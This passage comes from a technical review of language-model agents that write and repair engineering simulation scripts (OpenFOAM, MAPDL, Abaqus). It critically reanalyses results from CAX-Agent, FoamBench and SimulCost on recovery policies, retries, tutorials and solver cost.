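Yang and colleagues sorted the errors from all rounds into five categories. The largest was configuration errors, which are wrong settings for the solver, the materials, or the initial and boundary conditions. These made up 71.1% of errors in the picture cases and 44.9% in the text cases. Typical examples were missing parameters for a turbulence model and physical quantities with mismatched units. Yang and colleagues blame the limits of the model and a lack of information from related files.

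Geometric errors, such as a mesh that fails its quality check, made up a share of all errors that was 5.1 percentage points higher in the picture cases, where the shapes were more complex and a model could more easily get the corner coordinates wrong. Another category, missing files, came mostly from a poor initial plan of which files the case needed.

These percentages are shares of errors, not of cases. A case that passes after two corrections contributes two errors, but one that fails every round contributes about 20. The two failed picture cases therefore produced around 40% of the errors in their group. If both were stuck on configuration errors, they could explain much of the 71.1%.

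The "unknown type" category covers errors for which the Reviewer had too little information to find the cause or the faulty file. In the picture cases, subtracting configuration errors and the minimum possible share of geometric errors leaves at most about 24% of errors in this category. In the text cases, subtracting configuration errors alone leaves at most 55%. For these errors, the correction algorithm gives the label "unknown type error" instead of a diagnosis and a file path, so the InputWriter has no particular file to correct.

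The true share of such errors may be higher than recorded. The classification prompt contains only the error message and a list of the existing files, and it allows only two answers, "format error" or "Missing file". A model that follows the prompt therefore never answers "unknown", even when the message gives no clear cause. Some of these errors are probably classified as format errors, and the InputWriter then rewrites a file that may have had nothing wrong with it.

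## CAX-Agent: three ways to recover from failed structural simulations

In the fluid-flow systems, a language model writes nearly every correction. For common failures, a programmer could write the correction in advance, as a fixed rule that edits the script whenever a certain error appears in the log. A rule uses no tokens and behaves the same way every time, but it works only on errors the programmer expected.

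*CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in structural simulation. The agent works with MAPDL, an Ansys solver that computes how structures deform, vibrate and conduct heat. Each case is a single script in the solver's own language, APDL. The script builds the shape, divides it into small elements, applies the loads, solves the equations and plots the results.

The test had 50 tasks: 35 on static loads, ten on vibration and five on steady heat flow. Lin and colleagues kept the physics simple and used mostly beams, plates and cylinders, so that differences in outcome would come from the recovery policy rather than the difficulty of the tasks. They ran each task three times under each of three policies, for 450 runs in total. They set the sampling temperature to 0 and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model.

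### The three policies

With no recovery, the agent has two reasoning steps, just enough to write a script and run it once, and it cannot read the error log.

With rules only, the software reads the log after a failure and applies four fixed text changes where they fit:

1. If meshing failed, it doubles the element size and falls back on free meshing, which fills a shape without a regular pattern.
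2. If the solution did not converge, it adds commands that apply the load in several smaller steps.
3. If the element type caused the error, it substitutes a compatible type.
4. If the results to plot are missing, it points the script to the last load step that has results.

The changed script then runs once more.

In the model-only method, the model reads the log itself. If it tries to stop after a failed run, the software makes it diagnose the error and rewrite the script, up to three times.

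| Policy | Solver attempts | Reasoning steps | Model reads log | Completed runs | 95% interval | Task score (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 1 | 2 | no | 104 of 150 (69.3%) | 62.0–76.7% | 2.74 |
| Rules only | 2 | up to 12 | no | 116 of 150 (77.3%) | 70.6–84.0% | 3.17 |
| Model only | 4 | up to 12 | yes | 139 of 150 (92.7%) | 88.5–96.8% | 3.59 |

"Completed" means the run produced at least one image of results, even if the image was wrong. For the task score, two people rated every run from 0 to 4 without knowing which policy had produced it. Their ratings were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The table shows the first rater's averages. The second rater scored the runs 0.3 to 0.5 points lower on average but ranked the policies in the same order.

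The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the three runs of a task as independent. If the three runs always agreed, there would be only 50 independent results per policy. The intervals would then be about 1.7 times as wide, and those for the rules and the model would overlap. When Lin and colleagues repeated their comparisons with one average per task, the order of the policies did not change.

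The paper also reports a total score out of ten, on which the model's lead looks much larger (9.16, against 7.03 for the rules and 5.60 for no recovery). The completion rate and the human scores are better evidence than this total, because about four-fifths of the gap between the model and the rules comes from two scores that the software calculates, for autonomy and efficiency. Without recovery, no run received full marks for autonomy, not even the 104 that finished at the first attempt.

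### What the fixed rules added

Twelve more runs finished with the rules than with no recovery. If the rules had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.12), even assuming that all the runs were independent.

The gain in task score from the rules was not significant either (p = 0.173), and Lin and colleagues conclude that the rules do not reliably improve the output. But the average score rose by 0.43 points, about as much as the further gain when going from the rules to the model (0.42 points, p = 0.003). The p-values differ because the test compares ranks instead of averages. The rules probably turned some zeros into middling scores without adding many top ones. The first rule could easily do this, since a coarser mesh is easier to build but gives less accurate stresses.

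The scores for the rules also do not fit the completion count. An average of 3.17 over 150 runs makes 475 points, but 116 completed runs can earn at most 464, so at least 11 points must have gone to runs with no image to rate. Either the raters used some other output or one of the figures is wrong.

The comparison with no recovery doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The agent with rules had up to 12 reasoning steps to write its first script instead of two, so some of its 12 extra passes may come from better first drafts. But the tasks also gave the rules few chances to help. For example, linear static problems rarely fail to converge, so the second rule would seldom have applied.

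The model completed 35 more runs than no recovery did, equal to 76% of the 46 runs that failed without recovery. The equivalent figure for the rules was 26%, but the model had three retries and the rules had one. A success rate of 38% per retry would reach 76% after three, so the model's advantage on a single retry may be much smaller than its overall advantage. Lin and colleagues do not report how many runs passed at each retry.

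CAX-Agent's full design tries the rules first, then the model, then the model with more context, and finally asks a person. The experiment tested the first two steps separately, not in sequence. If the rules can repair about a quarter of failures, trying them first would save the tokens the model would have used on those repairs, though in the current design each rule-based change also requires confirmation.

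Zhang, Lao and colleagues (2026) use the two methods in the opposite order in *VFEAgent*. Their agent writes scripts for Abaqus, another structural solver. A model makes up to three repairs, and a fixed template produces the script only if they all fail. In their tests, every script ran after at most three repairs, so the agent never used the template. They did not test the agent without the repair loop, so the loop's contribution is unknown.

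VFEAgent also uses fixed rules to find errors before the solver starts. A program checks that the script submits the job, waits for it to finish, and does not delete a protected part of the model. If a check fails, the language model receives the finding and rewrites the script. This division makes sense because a rule that detects a missing command is much easier to write than one that repairs every script without it. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same kind of task to general models without the agent, 45% of the failures were of a type in which the script typically defined the structure correctly but never submitted the job. Such a script never starts the solver, so there is no solver error message for a reviewer to read.

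### The tasks that kept failing

Under the model-only policy, three tasks, all static problems, failed in at least two of their three runs and account for six to nine of the 11 failed runs. When Lin and colleagues inspected these tasks, the failures seemed to come more from thin walls and other mesh-sensitive features than from the number of parts. The agent solved some assemblies of several parts.

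Rewriting the script from the error log did not fix these meshing problems, and more retries of the same kind would probably have helped little. Lin and colleagues propose dividing the geometry into simpler regions and remeshing it before the solver runs.

By the same measure of two failures in three runs, ten tasks failed with the rules and 14 without recovery. None of these were vibration tasks, so the vibration tasks do little to distinguish the policies. The largest difference was in heat flow, where completion rose from eight of 15 runs (53%) without recovery to 14 of 15 (93%) with the model, though these are small samples.

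### Feedback or extra attempts

Compared with no recovery, the model-only policy has four attempts instead of one, up to 12 reasoning steps instead of two, and access to the log. Because these all change at once, the experiment cannot isolate the value of feedback.

The model used may be a fourth difference. In CAX-Agent's usual setup, a smaller local model, Qwen-27B, writes the first script, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes over when a task needs repair. If the experiment worked this way, some of the gain came from switching to a stronger model.

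Extra attempts alone could in principle explain the whole improvement. If each attempt independently succeeded 69.3% of the time, four attempts would solve about 99% of the tasks, more than the 92.7% that the model reached with feedback. That estimate is probably too high, because the attempts were not independent and the same tasks tended to fail again. Three tasks failed at least twice in three model-only runs, while fewer than one would be expected to do so if failures were random.

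The experiment partly tests fresh attempts, because it ran each task three times without recovery or feedback. An engineer could count the tasks that passed at least once, but the published totals only place that count between 36 and 50 of the 50 tasks (72% to 100%). The scores for individual tasks, which Lin and colleagues offer on request, would give the exact number.

As with MetaOpenFOAM, the low temperature would make that count a little unfair to fresh attempts, although the repeats did vary somewhat. Without recovery, 36 tasks passed at least two of their three runs. If those tasks had passed every run, there would have been at least 108 passes. The total was 104, so at least four of them passed twice and failed once.

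The extra reasoning steps are harder to assess, but a study of mechanical design suggests that more reasoning cannot simply replace feedback. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to design parts and assemblies from 50 engineering briefs. A structural solver tested whether each design met its requirements, such as those for stress and deflection. Raising a model's reasoning effort did not reliably improve its first attempt. On single parts, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 met 32.7% of the requirements at its second-highest effort setting and 27.5% at its highest.

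One round of solver feedback raised the share of requirements met by 13.4 percentage points on average, though only one of the 400 revised designs met all of its requirements. Son and colleagues did not test a second attempt without feedback, so the gain includes any benefit of simply trying again, although some of the feedback contained information that a fresh attempt could not have supplied. In a longer run with up to ten attempts, nine designs passed. Three had mostly correct physics from the start and had failed at first only because they lacked labels or data fields that the checking software needed.

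### What the retries cost

Lin and colleagues report that a typical successful run used 10,000 to 15,000 tokens for its first script. Each retry added more, but the total grew less than proportionally to the number of retries, which they attribute to caching. Caching reduces the bill, not the token count, so they may have counted only uncached tokens. They do not give total tokens, costs or solver times for each policy.

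The completion counts allow a rough estimate of token use per solved case. The estimate counts the tokens for one first script as one unit and assumes that 46 of the 150 first scripts fail before recovery under each policy. Without recovery, the agent uses 150 units to solve 104 cases, or 1.44 units per solved case. With rule-based recovery, the figure is 1.29 if the rules' changes use no tokens.

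The model's retries are more expensive. The 11 runs that never passed used three retries each, and the 35 recovered runs used between one and three, for a total of 68 to 138. If each retry cost as much as a first script, a solved case would cost between 1.57 and 2.07 units. For the loop to cost no more per solved case than running without recovery, a retry could cost at most about 37% to 74% of a first script, depending on how many retries the recovered runs needed.

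In the fluid-flow systems, the loop reduced the tokens used per solved case. It is less likely to do so here because 69% of first scripts already worked, so there are fewer failed scripts to fix. The loop may still be worthwhile, since an engineer who needs all 50 results would otherwise have to repair the failed scripts by hand.

### Repair against fresh attempts at a similar cost

Two studies of other kinds of simulation come closer to a fair comparison between repair and fresh attempts.

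In *PhysCodeBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes, such as a cloth falling over a sphere. Each program was scored out of 100, with half the points for running and producing a proper video and half for how well the video matched the request and how smoothly it moved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.9 with one attempt, 39.8 with up to three corrections, and 40.4 with the best of five fresh attempts.

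The small lead for fresh attempts is not convincing, because they always used five generations, while correction used at most four and stopped when the program ran. The researchers also chose the best of the five by its similarity to the request, and that similarity makes up a quarter of the score. Correction therefore did about as well with fewer generations, but neither method helped much.

Training made a far larger difference. Xie and colleagues built a system with separate models for writing, correcting and refining programs. It scored 33.7 before they trained each model for its role and 67.2 afterwards. The trained system cost three times as much to run as a single agent.

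In the other study, *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a current model, GPT-6 Astra, set up household tasks for a simulated robot, such as moving a cup to a sink. When a setup failed, the agent either drew a new one or used the error report to revise the old one. Drawing new setups produced a usable task file for 96.5% of the initial candidates, and revising produced one for 97.2%. Revising took 23.3 seconds and 0.31 model calls per saved task, compared with 21.6 seconds and 0.12 calls for drawing new setups.

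The last few tasks took more calls and time than average. For 1,000 candidates, repair would save seven more tasks but take about 185 more model calls and 30 more minutes, or about 26 calls and more than four minutes per additional task. Wang and colleagues do not say how many candidates they compared, so the difference of 0.7 percentage points could be due to chance.

Fresh draws are also easier here than in engineering. The model chooses settings for a ready-made type of task instead of writing a whole script. It can switch to another cup or kitchen if the first one causes trouble, whereas an engineer has to simulate the part in question, such as a thin-walled bracket.

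Code generation provides more controlled evidence. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* reported mixed results for repair with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those results are now mainly of historical interest. In Arimbur's newer comparison, repair matched or beat five fresh attempts for three of four models and used fewer tokens for all four. However, the token comparison is misleading because it counts all five fresh attempts at every problem, even when the first one passed. For Llama 3.3 70B, stopping at the first pass would have cut the total for fresh attempts from 231,000 tokens to roughly 70,000, well below the 112,000 that repair used. Repair's only advantage for that model would then be a slightly higher pass rate. With the same change, fresh attempts would probably use fewer tokens than repair for the other three models too.

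Verma tested whether the content of the feedback had an effect beyond that of seeing the failed program. Some retries included the program and its test results, while others included the program and only a notice that it was wrong. The test results made no measurable difference at any of the three model sizes. A test of CAX-Agent could use the same design, with the MAPDL log included in some retries and only a notice that the run failed in others.

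Verma tested only small models, but Adnan and Kuhn used models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model its failed programs with the values of the variables written beside each line. This solved 29.5% of the tasks that ordinary repair had left unsolved, while fresh attempts with the same maximum number of model calls solved 22.4%. The success rate of fresh attempts fell from 26% for the smallest model to 16% for the largest, while repair with the variable values stayed at about 30%. Larger models leave harder tasks unsolved, and Adnan and Kuhn suggest that these models also tend to write the same wrong program again. If this also holds for APDL scripts, fresh attempts by a model as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.6 would recover fewer failures than the results from small models suggest.

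## A general coding agent on FoamBench: what each extra solver call adds

Foam-Agent, SwarmFoam and CAX-Agent each have a correction loop built around one solver. General coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already come with a loop. Their harness, the software around the model, lets the model read and edit files, run commands and see the output. If OpenFOAM stops with an error, the agent can correct the file and run the case again without a separate reviewer.

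In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) tested general coding agents on the 110 basic cases of FoamBench. (CAE stands for computer-aided engineering.) They added only a prompt, with no solver-specific software. They counted a case as solved if the computed flow was close enough to a reference solution, which is stricter than requiring the run to finish.

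| Harness | Model | Cases solved (of 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.5 | 102 |
| CodeWhale | DeepSeek V4 | 98 |
| opencode | Qwen3.5-Plus | 85 |

Each model ran in a different harness, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Shi and Zhang ran each configuration once. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is about 91% to 99%, but it should be wider because the cases come in groups of ten, with each group based on one tutorial.

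### Two calls before any repair

For Opus 4.6, Shi and Zhang also counted how many cases the agent solved under different caps on OpenFOAM calls. A call is one run of any OpenFOAM program, including the mesh generator and the solver. Reading or editing files doesn't count as a call.

The first two columns below are the paper's results. The other columns are calculated from them, assuming that the counts come from a single set of runs and that each unsolved case used every call the cap allowed.

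| Cap on calls | Cases solved | Additional cases | Additional calls | Calls per additional case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 79 | 78 | 109 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 85 | 6 | 31 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 99 | 14 | 36–50 | 2.6–3.6 |
| 10 | 106 | 7 | 27–55 | 3.9–7.9 |

The baseline without repair is a cap of two calls, because the agent normally needs one call to build the mesh with `blockMesh` and another to run the solver. At that cap, it solved 71.8% of the cases. Raising the cap to ten added 27 cases and brought the success rate to 96.4%. Shi and Zhang apply the label "no repair" to the first row, where the cap is one call. Only one case passed there, and they do not explain how. Using that row as the baseline would attribute 105 solved cases to repair instead of 27.

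Even 27 is probably too many, because some cases need more than two programs. In a dam-break simulation, for example, the `setFields` utility puts the water in place before the solver starts. Shi and Zhang attribute part of the gain at five calls to cases that need `setFields` or `topoSet`, a utility that selects groups of cells. An agent can solve such a case on the first attempt and still use three or more calls.

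This effect could be large. Two of FoamBench's 11 tutorials, the dam break and a shallow flow over a bump, start with different amounts of water in different places, and together they account for 20 of the 110 cases. If no other tutorial needs an extra utility, repair added between seven and 27 successes. The lower figure assumes that all 20 cases passed at the first attempt, which would bring first-attempt successes to 99.

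The third call added fewer cases than the fourth and fifth, perhaps because many corrections take two calls. If the agent changes the mesh after a failed run, it has to rebuild the mesh and then rerun the solver. A third call is enough only when the mesh generator failed the first time, or when the solver failed for a reason that left the mesh usable.

A cap of ten calls therefore allows about four full corrections after the first attempt. Foam-Agent's limit of ten loops allows more. Each loop runs the whole `Allrun` script, including the mesh and solver, so ten loops would take around 20 calls on the same count. Shi and Zhang describe the repair budget as fixed across their comparison, but one limit counts calls and the other counts loops.

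### What the extra calls cost

With a cap of ten solver calls, the agent solved one case in one call, 78 in two, six in three, 14 in four or five, and seven in six to ten. If the four unsolved cases used all ten, the total is between 313 and 355 calls, or 2.8 to 3.2 per case. With a cap of two, the total is 219, or 2.0 per case.

Raising the cap therefore increased calls by 43% to 62% and solved cases by 34%, which works out to 3.5 to 5 extra calls for each additional case. Calls per solved case rose slightly, from 2.8 to between 3.0 and 3.3. In Foam-Agent, by contrast, the loop lowered the tokens used per solved case, because a correction took far fewer tokens than a first draft. A call count doesn't capture that difference, because it counts every call equally.

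The four failed cases may have used fewer than ten calls each. The agent never sees the reference solution, so it is likely to stop if the solver runs without errors but produces the wrong flow. Shi and Zhang describe the most common failure as a complete case that fails the final check, for example because the solution diverged or the fields were wrong. If all four failed cases stopped after two calls, each additional solved case took 2.3 to 3.9 calls.

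Shi and Zhang do not report running times or token use for these runs, and the number of calls is a poor guide to either. A call to `blockMesh` on a small case is usually much quicker than a call to the solver, and an agent can use many tokens reading files between calls.

They conclude that the curve levels off at ten calls, with negligible benefit from any more. But they tested no higher cap, and calls six to ten solved seven of the 11 remaining cases. On average, each of those calls solved about 18% of the cases still unsolved, almost the same rate as the third call, which solved six of 31. In Arimbur's test on short Python problems, the smallest model's success rate fell sharply after the second attempt. FoamBench shows no such decline up to ten calls, although 11 cases are too few to establish a trend. With four cases left, a higher cap could raise the overall success rate by at most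 3.6 percentage points.

### Asking the agent to check its own work

Shi and Zhang also tested a form of correction that needs no extra solver calls. They added a prompt instruction requiring the agent to reflect on the case files and the solver script before starting the solver. Opus 4.6 solved 106 cases with the instruction and 106 without it.

One likely reason is that rereading the files gives the model no new evidence. It got the name `movingwall` wrong when it wrote the files, and it may well make the same mistake when it checks them. An OpenFOAM error message gives it information it did not have. Self-critique can still catch slips that the model is able to recognize, but Shi and Zhang suggest that current models already reread their work without being told to.

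Their test was also unlikely to find a benefit, because only four cases were still unsolved without the extra check and the standard prompt already requires detailed checks. The agent has to compare the request with a similar tutorial before writing any files, covering points such as dimensions, mesh resolution and boundary types. Before running anything, it also has to confirm that every patch in the mesh has an entry in every field file. The experiment therefore measured only the benefit of adding another check to these. The extra check might also have saved some calls by catching errors before the solver ran, but Shi and Zhang report only the number of solved cases for this comparison.

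They take the result as evidence that reviewer-style additions are unnecessary once an agent gets feedback from the solver. This is compatible with the large gain from Foam-Agent's reviewer, which uses the same solver error messages that a general coding agent reads on its command line. The self-critique experiment leaves out these messages, so it provides little evidence about whether a separate reviewer with access to the log would help.

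### Tutorials instead of more rounds

An agent can also avoid errors by starting from a working example. OpenFOAM comes with a library of tutorial cases, and Shi and Zhang varied how Opus 4.6 used it. Without tutorials, the agent solved 89 of the 110 cases (80.9%). With a list of tutorials that it could open but didn't have to, it solved 102 (92.7%). When the prompt required it to read the relevant tutorial first, it solved 106 (96.4%). The four-case difference between optional and required reading could be chance, but the gain of 17 cases from no tutorials to required reading is too large to dismiss as chance.

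Requiring the agent to read tutorials reduced the need for repair. It solved 85 cases within three solver calls and 99 within five, compared with only 89 under the full budget without tutorials. Reading a tutorial uses tokens but no solver time.

Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect with a weaker model, MiniMax M2.1, on nine FoamBench cases that experts had derived from tutorials. Four of the nine runs reached the required end time with the opencode harness's default prompt. All nine did when the researchers prompted the agent to copy a similar tutorial and make small changes. The agent also used fewer tokens and tool calls, since it no longer wrote most files from scratch.

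The second prompt also told the agent how to use error logs, so the gain does not come from tutorials alone. The agent with the default prompt could often fix simple errors from the log too, but it then chose unstable or inconsistent settings, and the simulation failed before finishing. A tutorial supplies settings that already work together, whereas a log usually shows one fault at a time.

The benefit was smaller with GPT-5.2, a stronger model. Xiao and colleagues tried both prompts on four cases of flow around an obstacle, and the agent completed all four with either prompt. With the tutorial prompt, the agent still used fewer tokens on average but made many more tool calls, largely because it searched more tutorials. Most of these calls only read files or ran shell commands, so they would add little solver time.

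Older models depended heavily on tutorials, even when they had a correction loop. When Somasekharan and colleagues ran Foam-Agent with its reviewer but without its tutorial search, the share of basic cases that ran fell from 83.6% to 47.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, it fell from 57.3% to 0.9%, or one case.

Tutorials are unusually helpful on FoamBench because they also contain details that the basic requests leave out. Somasekharan and colleagues kept the geometry descriptions in these requests short, expecting agents to find the rest in the tutorials. For example, the request for flow over a forward-facing step gives the speed, temperature and time step, but not the size of the duct or the step. An agent without the tutorial has to guess these dimensions or remember them from training. Opus 4.6 still solved 89 cases, which suggests that it remembers many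 of OpenFOAM's tutorials or found them on the machine by itself.

An engineer with a new duct would have to specify its dimensions, since no tutorial contains them. A tutorial could still help with the file format and solver settings, but the gain would probably differ from 15.5 percentage points. In Shi and Zhang's other tests, tutorials made little difference. On 45 tasks for PyChrono, a package that simulates moving bodies and structures, requiring the agent to read tutorials raised the number solved from 22 to 25, which could easily be chance. On 12 tasks for FEniCS, a finite-element package, the agent solved everything with or without tutorials.

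In Shi and Zhang's figures, raising the cap from two calls to ten added 27 cases, while the tutorials added 17. They still call the tutorials their largest measured gain, setting repair aside because every modern harness already provides it. That is reasonable when deciding what a developer should build. But the extra utility calls leave a wide range for repair's effect, so it is uncertain whether repair or the tutorials added more cases.

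### Are specialized agents still necessary?

Shi and Zhang conclude that a single general agent matches or beats specialized multi-agent systems. Their main evidence compares two different measures. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code matched a reference solution in 96.4% of the FoamBench cases, while the 88.2% for Foam-Agent is its rate of execution success alone. Yue and colleagues reported that figure, and *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) also lists it as execution success in a comparison of agent studies.

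Foam-Agent's published result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 33.6%, or 37 cases, when scored by comparing flow fields. Correcting the mismatch therefore widens the general agent's lead from nine cases to 69. Even this comparison may not be exact, because Somasekharan and colleagues allow the same 10% error in every case, while Shi and Zhang refer to a threshold for each case. The choice of test has a large effect, since Shi and Zhang found differences of about 20 points between two ways of scoring FoamBench runs.

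The general harness's lead of 69 cases over Foam-Agent may come partly from its model, which is about two years newer, as Shi and Zhang acknowledge. They took the specialized systems' results from earlier papers and did not rerun those systems with a new model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the harness itself is better than Foam-Agent's team of agents.

The best available check is to compare the general agent with Foam-Agent running on the same model, Opus 4.6. In Foam-Agent's README, Yue and colleagues report success rates of 85.45% with ten loops and 100% with 25. The general agent did better than the ten-loop version, despite having room for fewer corrections, and slightly worse than the 25-loop version. The README does not define success, so the 100% could include runs with the wrong flow.

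With OpenAI's models, the general agent has a much clearer lead. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 102 cases, while GPT-5.4 in Foam-Agent solved only about 50, even with 25 loops. A difference in scoring cannot explain the gap, because a case must run before its flow can match the reference. GPT-5.5 is newer, but one version seems unlikely to double the success rate. Foam-Agent's fixed sequence of roles may work poorly with some models.

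Shi and Zhang's results on other benchmarks are less informative, because the sets are small and older systems had already solved nearly all the cases in several of them. One of the baselines also looks too high. Shi and Zhang list MetaOpenFOAM as solving all eight of its original tasks, but Chen and colleagues reported that 85% of runs passed, with ten runs per task. Qwen3.5-Plus solved only four of the eight tasks, while Opus 4.6 solved all eight with one run each. MetaOpenFOAM's perfect score may count any task that passed at least once, in which case Opus 4.6 did better than the comparison suggests.

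### How much expertise is in the prompt

The general agent also had more help with OpenFOAM than the word "generic" implies. Shi and Zhang publish their full prompt and acknowledge that it contains engineering judgment. The prompt specifies which tutorial files to read, which settings to preserve and how to recover from errors. For instance, the agent must change its approach if the same error occurs three times.

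Some of these rules match Foam-Agent's. Both prompts forbid changes to the user's parameters, and their rules on undefined keywords use the same example. The general agent has no separate reviewer, but its prompt includes some of the instructions that Foam-Agent gives its reviewer.

Other rules in the prompt seem to come from the test cases. One requires the agent to keep a water depth of 0.009 m over a bump, even if the request is for uniform initial conditions, and one of FoamBench's 11 tutorials is a shallow flow over a square bump. The prompt also includes a warning that changing the tutorial's mesh without being asked would make the case fail the evaluation. In real work, an engineer might want a finer mesh for a more accurate answer.

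Shi and Zhang do not mention developing the prompt on a separate set of cases. If they wrote these rules after seeing failures on FoamBench, 96.4% overstates how well the agent would do on new problems. They also left out FoamBench's 16 advanced cases, which would have been a harder test.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that one agent can do the work of several, but weaker evidence that it can do so without specialist knowledge. Shi and Zhang argue that developers should focus on supplying that knowledge.

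*EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It stores CFD expertise in separate modules, called skills, that developers can reuse in different agents. A correction loop uses evidence from the simulation to diagnose failures and guide repairs. Yin and colleagues tested the system on a new benchmark that separately scores whether the run finished, whether the numerical solution was sound, and whether the output included the quantities the user requested. Their agent had a substantially higher acceptance rate than the baseline agents. This supports the value of specialist knowledge and shows that developers can supply it without building a whole new system.

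Specialized agents may also remain worthwhile where money matters more than the last few percentage points. Shi and Zhang suggest that a small specialized agent might match a larger general model at a lower price, but they did not test this. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) provides some evidence on cost by comparing Foam-Agent and MetaOpenFOAM with a coding agent that had a short introduction to OpenFOAM and a file-checking tool. The test covered 30 cases and checked the files without running the solver.

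The coding agent avoided the missing files that lowered the other two systems' scores, but it cost roughly ten times as much per task. Foam-Agent produced all the required files in 19 of the 30 cases. Even if the coding agent had done so in all 30, Foam-Agent would have cost about one-sixth as much per complete case. Neither system's cost in this test includes repairs after solver errors, so the ratio could change once the solver runs and incomplete cases need correcting.

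## SimulCost: when every correction needs another solver run

A solver stops at a misspelt patch name, but with a grid that is too coarse it finishes and gives an inaccurate answer. To detect the error, an engineer has to refine the grid, run the solver again and see how much the answer changes. Each correction therefore takes another complete run, usually longer than the last.

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models handle this trade-off. In each task, the model chooses one numerical setting, such as the number of grid cells or the size of the time step, while the others stay at reasonable values. The simulation has to meet a given tolerance using as little computation as the model can manage.

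The current version of the benchmark has 12 simulators, covering fluid flow, heat, solid mechanics and plasma physics. The main results come from 11 of them, with 2,643 tasks that allow a single guess and 2,304 that allow repeated trials. Cao and colleagues report the twelfth, a plasma code called EPOCH, separately because they measure its cost differently. The conference summary of *SimulCost* lists 13 simulators and slightly different results, apparently from an earlier version.

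### How the benchmark counts solver cost

Cao and colleagues count the solver's main operations because running times depend on the computer. For a one-dimensional gas flow, they multiply the number of cells by the number of time steps. Doubling the number of cells also halves the time step, so it quadruples the count. Doubling the cells in each direction multiplies the count by about eight in two dimensions and 16 in three. EPOCH's operations are too hard to count, so they measure its running time on one particular machine.

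The benchmark leaves out the cost of the language model. That makes sense for simulations that run for hours, but many of the benchmark's own simulations, which stand in for more expensive ones, are so small that the model calls probably cost more than the solver.

The baseline is a brute-force scan, which needs no language model. For a grid, it starts with a few cells and doubles their number until two successive results agree within the tolerance. Cao and colleagues removed every task that the scan could not solve, so its success rate on the remaining tasks should be 100%.

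### One shock tube, several routes

One task uses the Sod shock tube, a standard test in which high-pressure gas expands into low-pressure gas. The model sets the number of cells, and at the highest accuracy level the relative error must not exceed 0.01.

In single-round mode, the model chooses once. In multi-round mode, it has up to ten trials. After each trial, the feedback gives the estimated error, whether the result has converged, and the total computation used so far. The error estimate comes from comparing the run with another that has twice as many cells.

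Example runs in the benchmark's prompts imply that a run with *n* cells costs about 1.75*n*². Suppose that 1,024 cells is the coarsest grid that passes and that the scan starts at 128. (Both numbers are for illustration.)

| Route | Grids tried | Cost (millions) | Cost relative to scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 2.44 | 1.0 |
| Perfect first guess | 1,024 | 1.84 | 0.75 |
| Good second trial | 256, 1,024 | 1.95 | 0.80 |
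| Third trial too fine | 256, 512, 2,048 | 7.91 | 3.2 |

The scan is hard to beat because its three coarse runs together use only a third as much compute as its last one. A perfect guess therefore saves only 25%, while a guess that is one doubling too fine uses three times as much compute as the whole scan. In three dimensions, a perfect guess would save only about 6%. A perfect guess saves more with time steps, because each halving only doubles the compute, so the scan uses nearly twice as much as its final run.

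The compute figures in the table leave out the finer runs that check each result, because the benchmark does not count them toward the model's total. An engineer would have to run them, and on this problem each takes four times as much compute as the run it checks. The pseudocode for the scan does add the compute for evaluating each result to the scan's total. If that total includes the finer runs, the published comparison favors the models.

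### How much feedback helped

Cao and colleagues tested five models, all released in 2024 or 2025. The table gives their success rates, averaged over the 11 simulators.

| Model | One guess | One guess, high accuracy | Up to ten trials | Up to ten trials, high accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 49.9% | 80.8% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 41.0% | 66.1% | 66.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 33.8% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
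| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 34.6% | 67.7% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.8% | 34.4% | 70.6% | 69.5% |

The conference version has similar ranges: 46–65% for one guess, 35–55% for one guess at high accuracy, and 72–81% with feedback.

A second analysis compares the two modes on matched tasks and gives higher rates. GPT-5 rises from 63.5% to 88.7%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 57.7% to 66.5%. The difference from the table's averages seems to come from weighting. The table gives equal weight to each setting of each simulator, so a simulator with few tasks can lower the average considerably. The solid materials simulator, for example, has only 65 tasks, and GPT-5 solved about 40% of them even with feedback. Weighting every task equally would raise GPT-5's average in the table from 80.8% to about 87%.

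With feedback, Claude gained 8.8 percentage points overall. It did 3.3 points worse on low-accuracy tasks (p = 0.068), but gained 11.7 points at medium accuracy and 18.1 at high accuracy, both with p < 0.001. SimulCost lists the 0.068 beside the overall gain, which makes that gain look statistically uncertain, but the p-value applies only to the low-accuracy tasks.

Across all models, feedback added 30.5 points at high accuracy and 10.7 at low accuracy. A strict tolerance leaves a narrower range of acceptable values, so a single guess is more likely to miss it. As in the earlier experiments, the gain reflects both the feedback and the extra attempts. More reasoning did not replace the extra trials, since GPT-5's reasoning setting had no significant overall effect. On high-accuracy tasks with feedback, GPT-5 solved 84.8% at the lowest setting and 76.0% at the highest.

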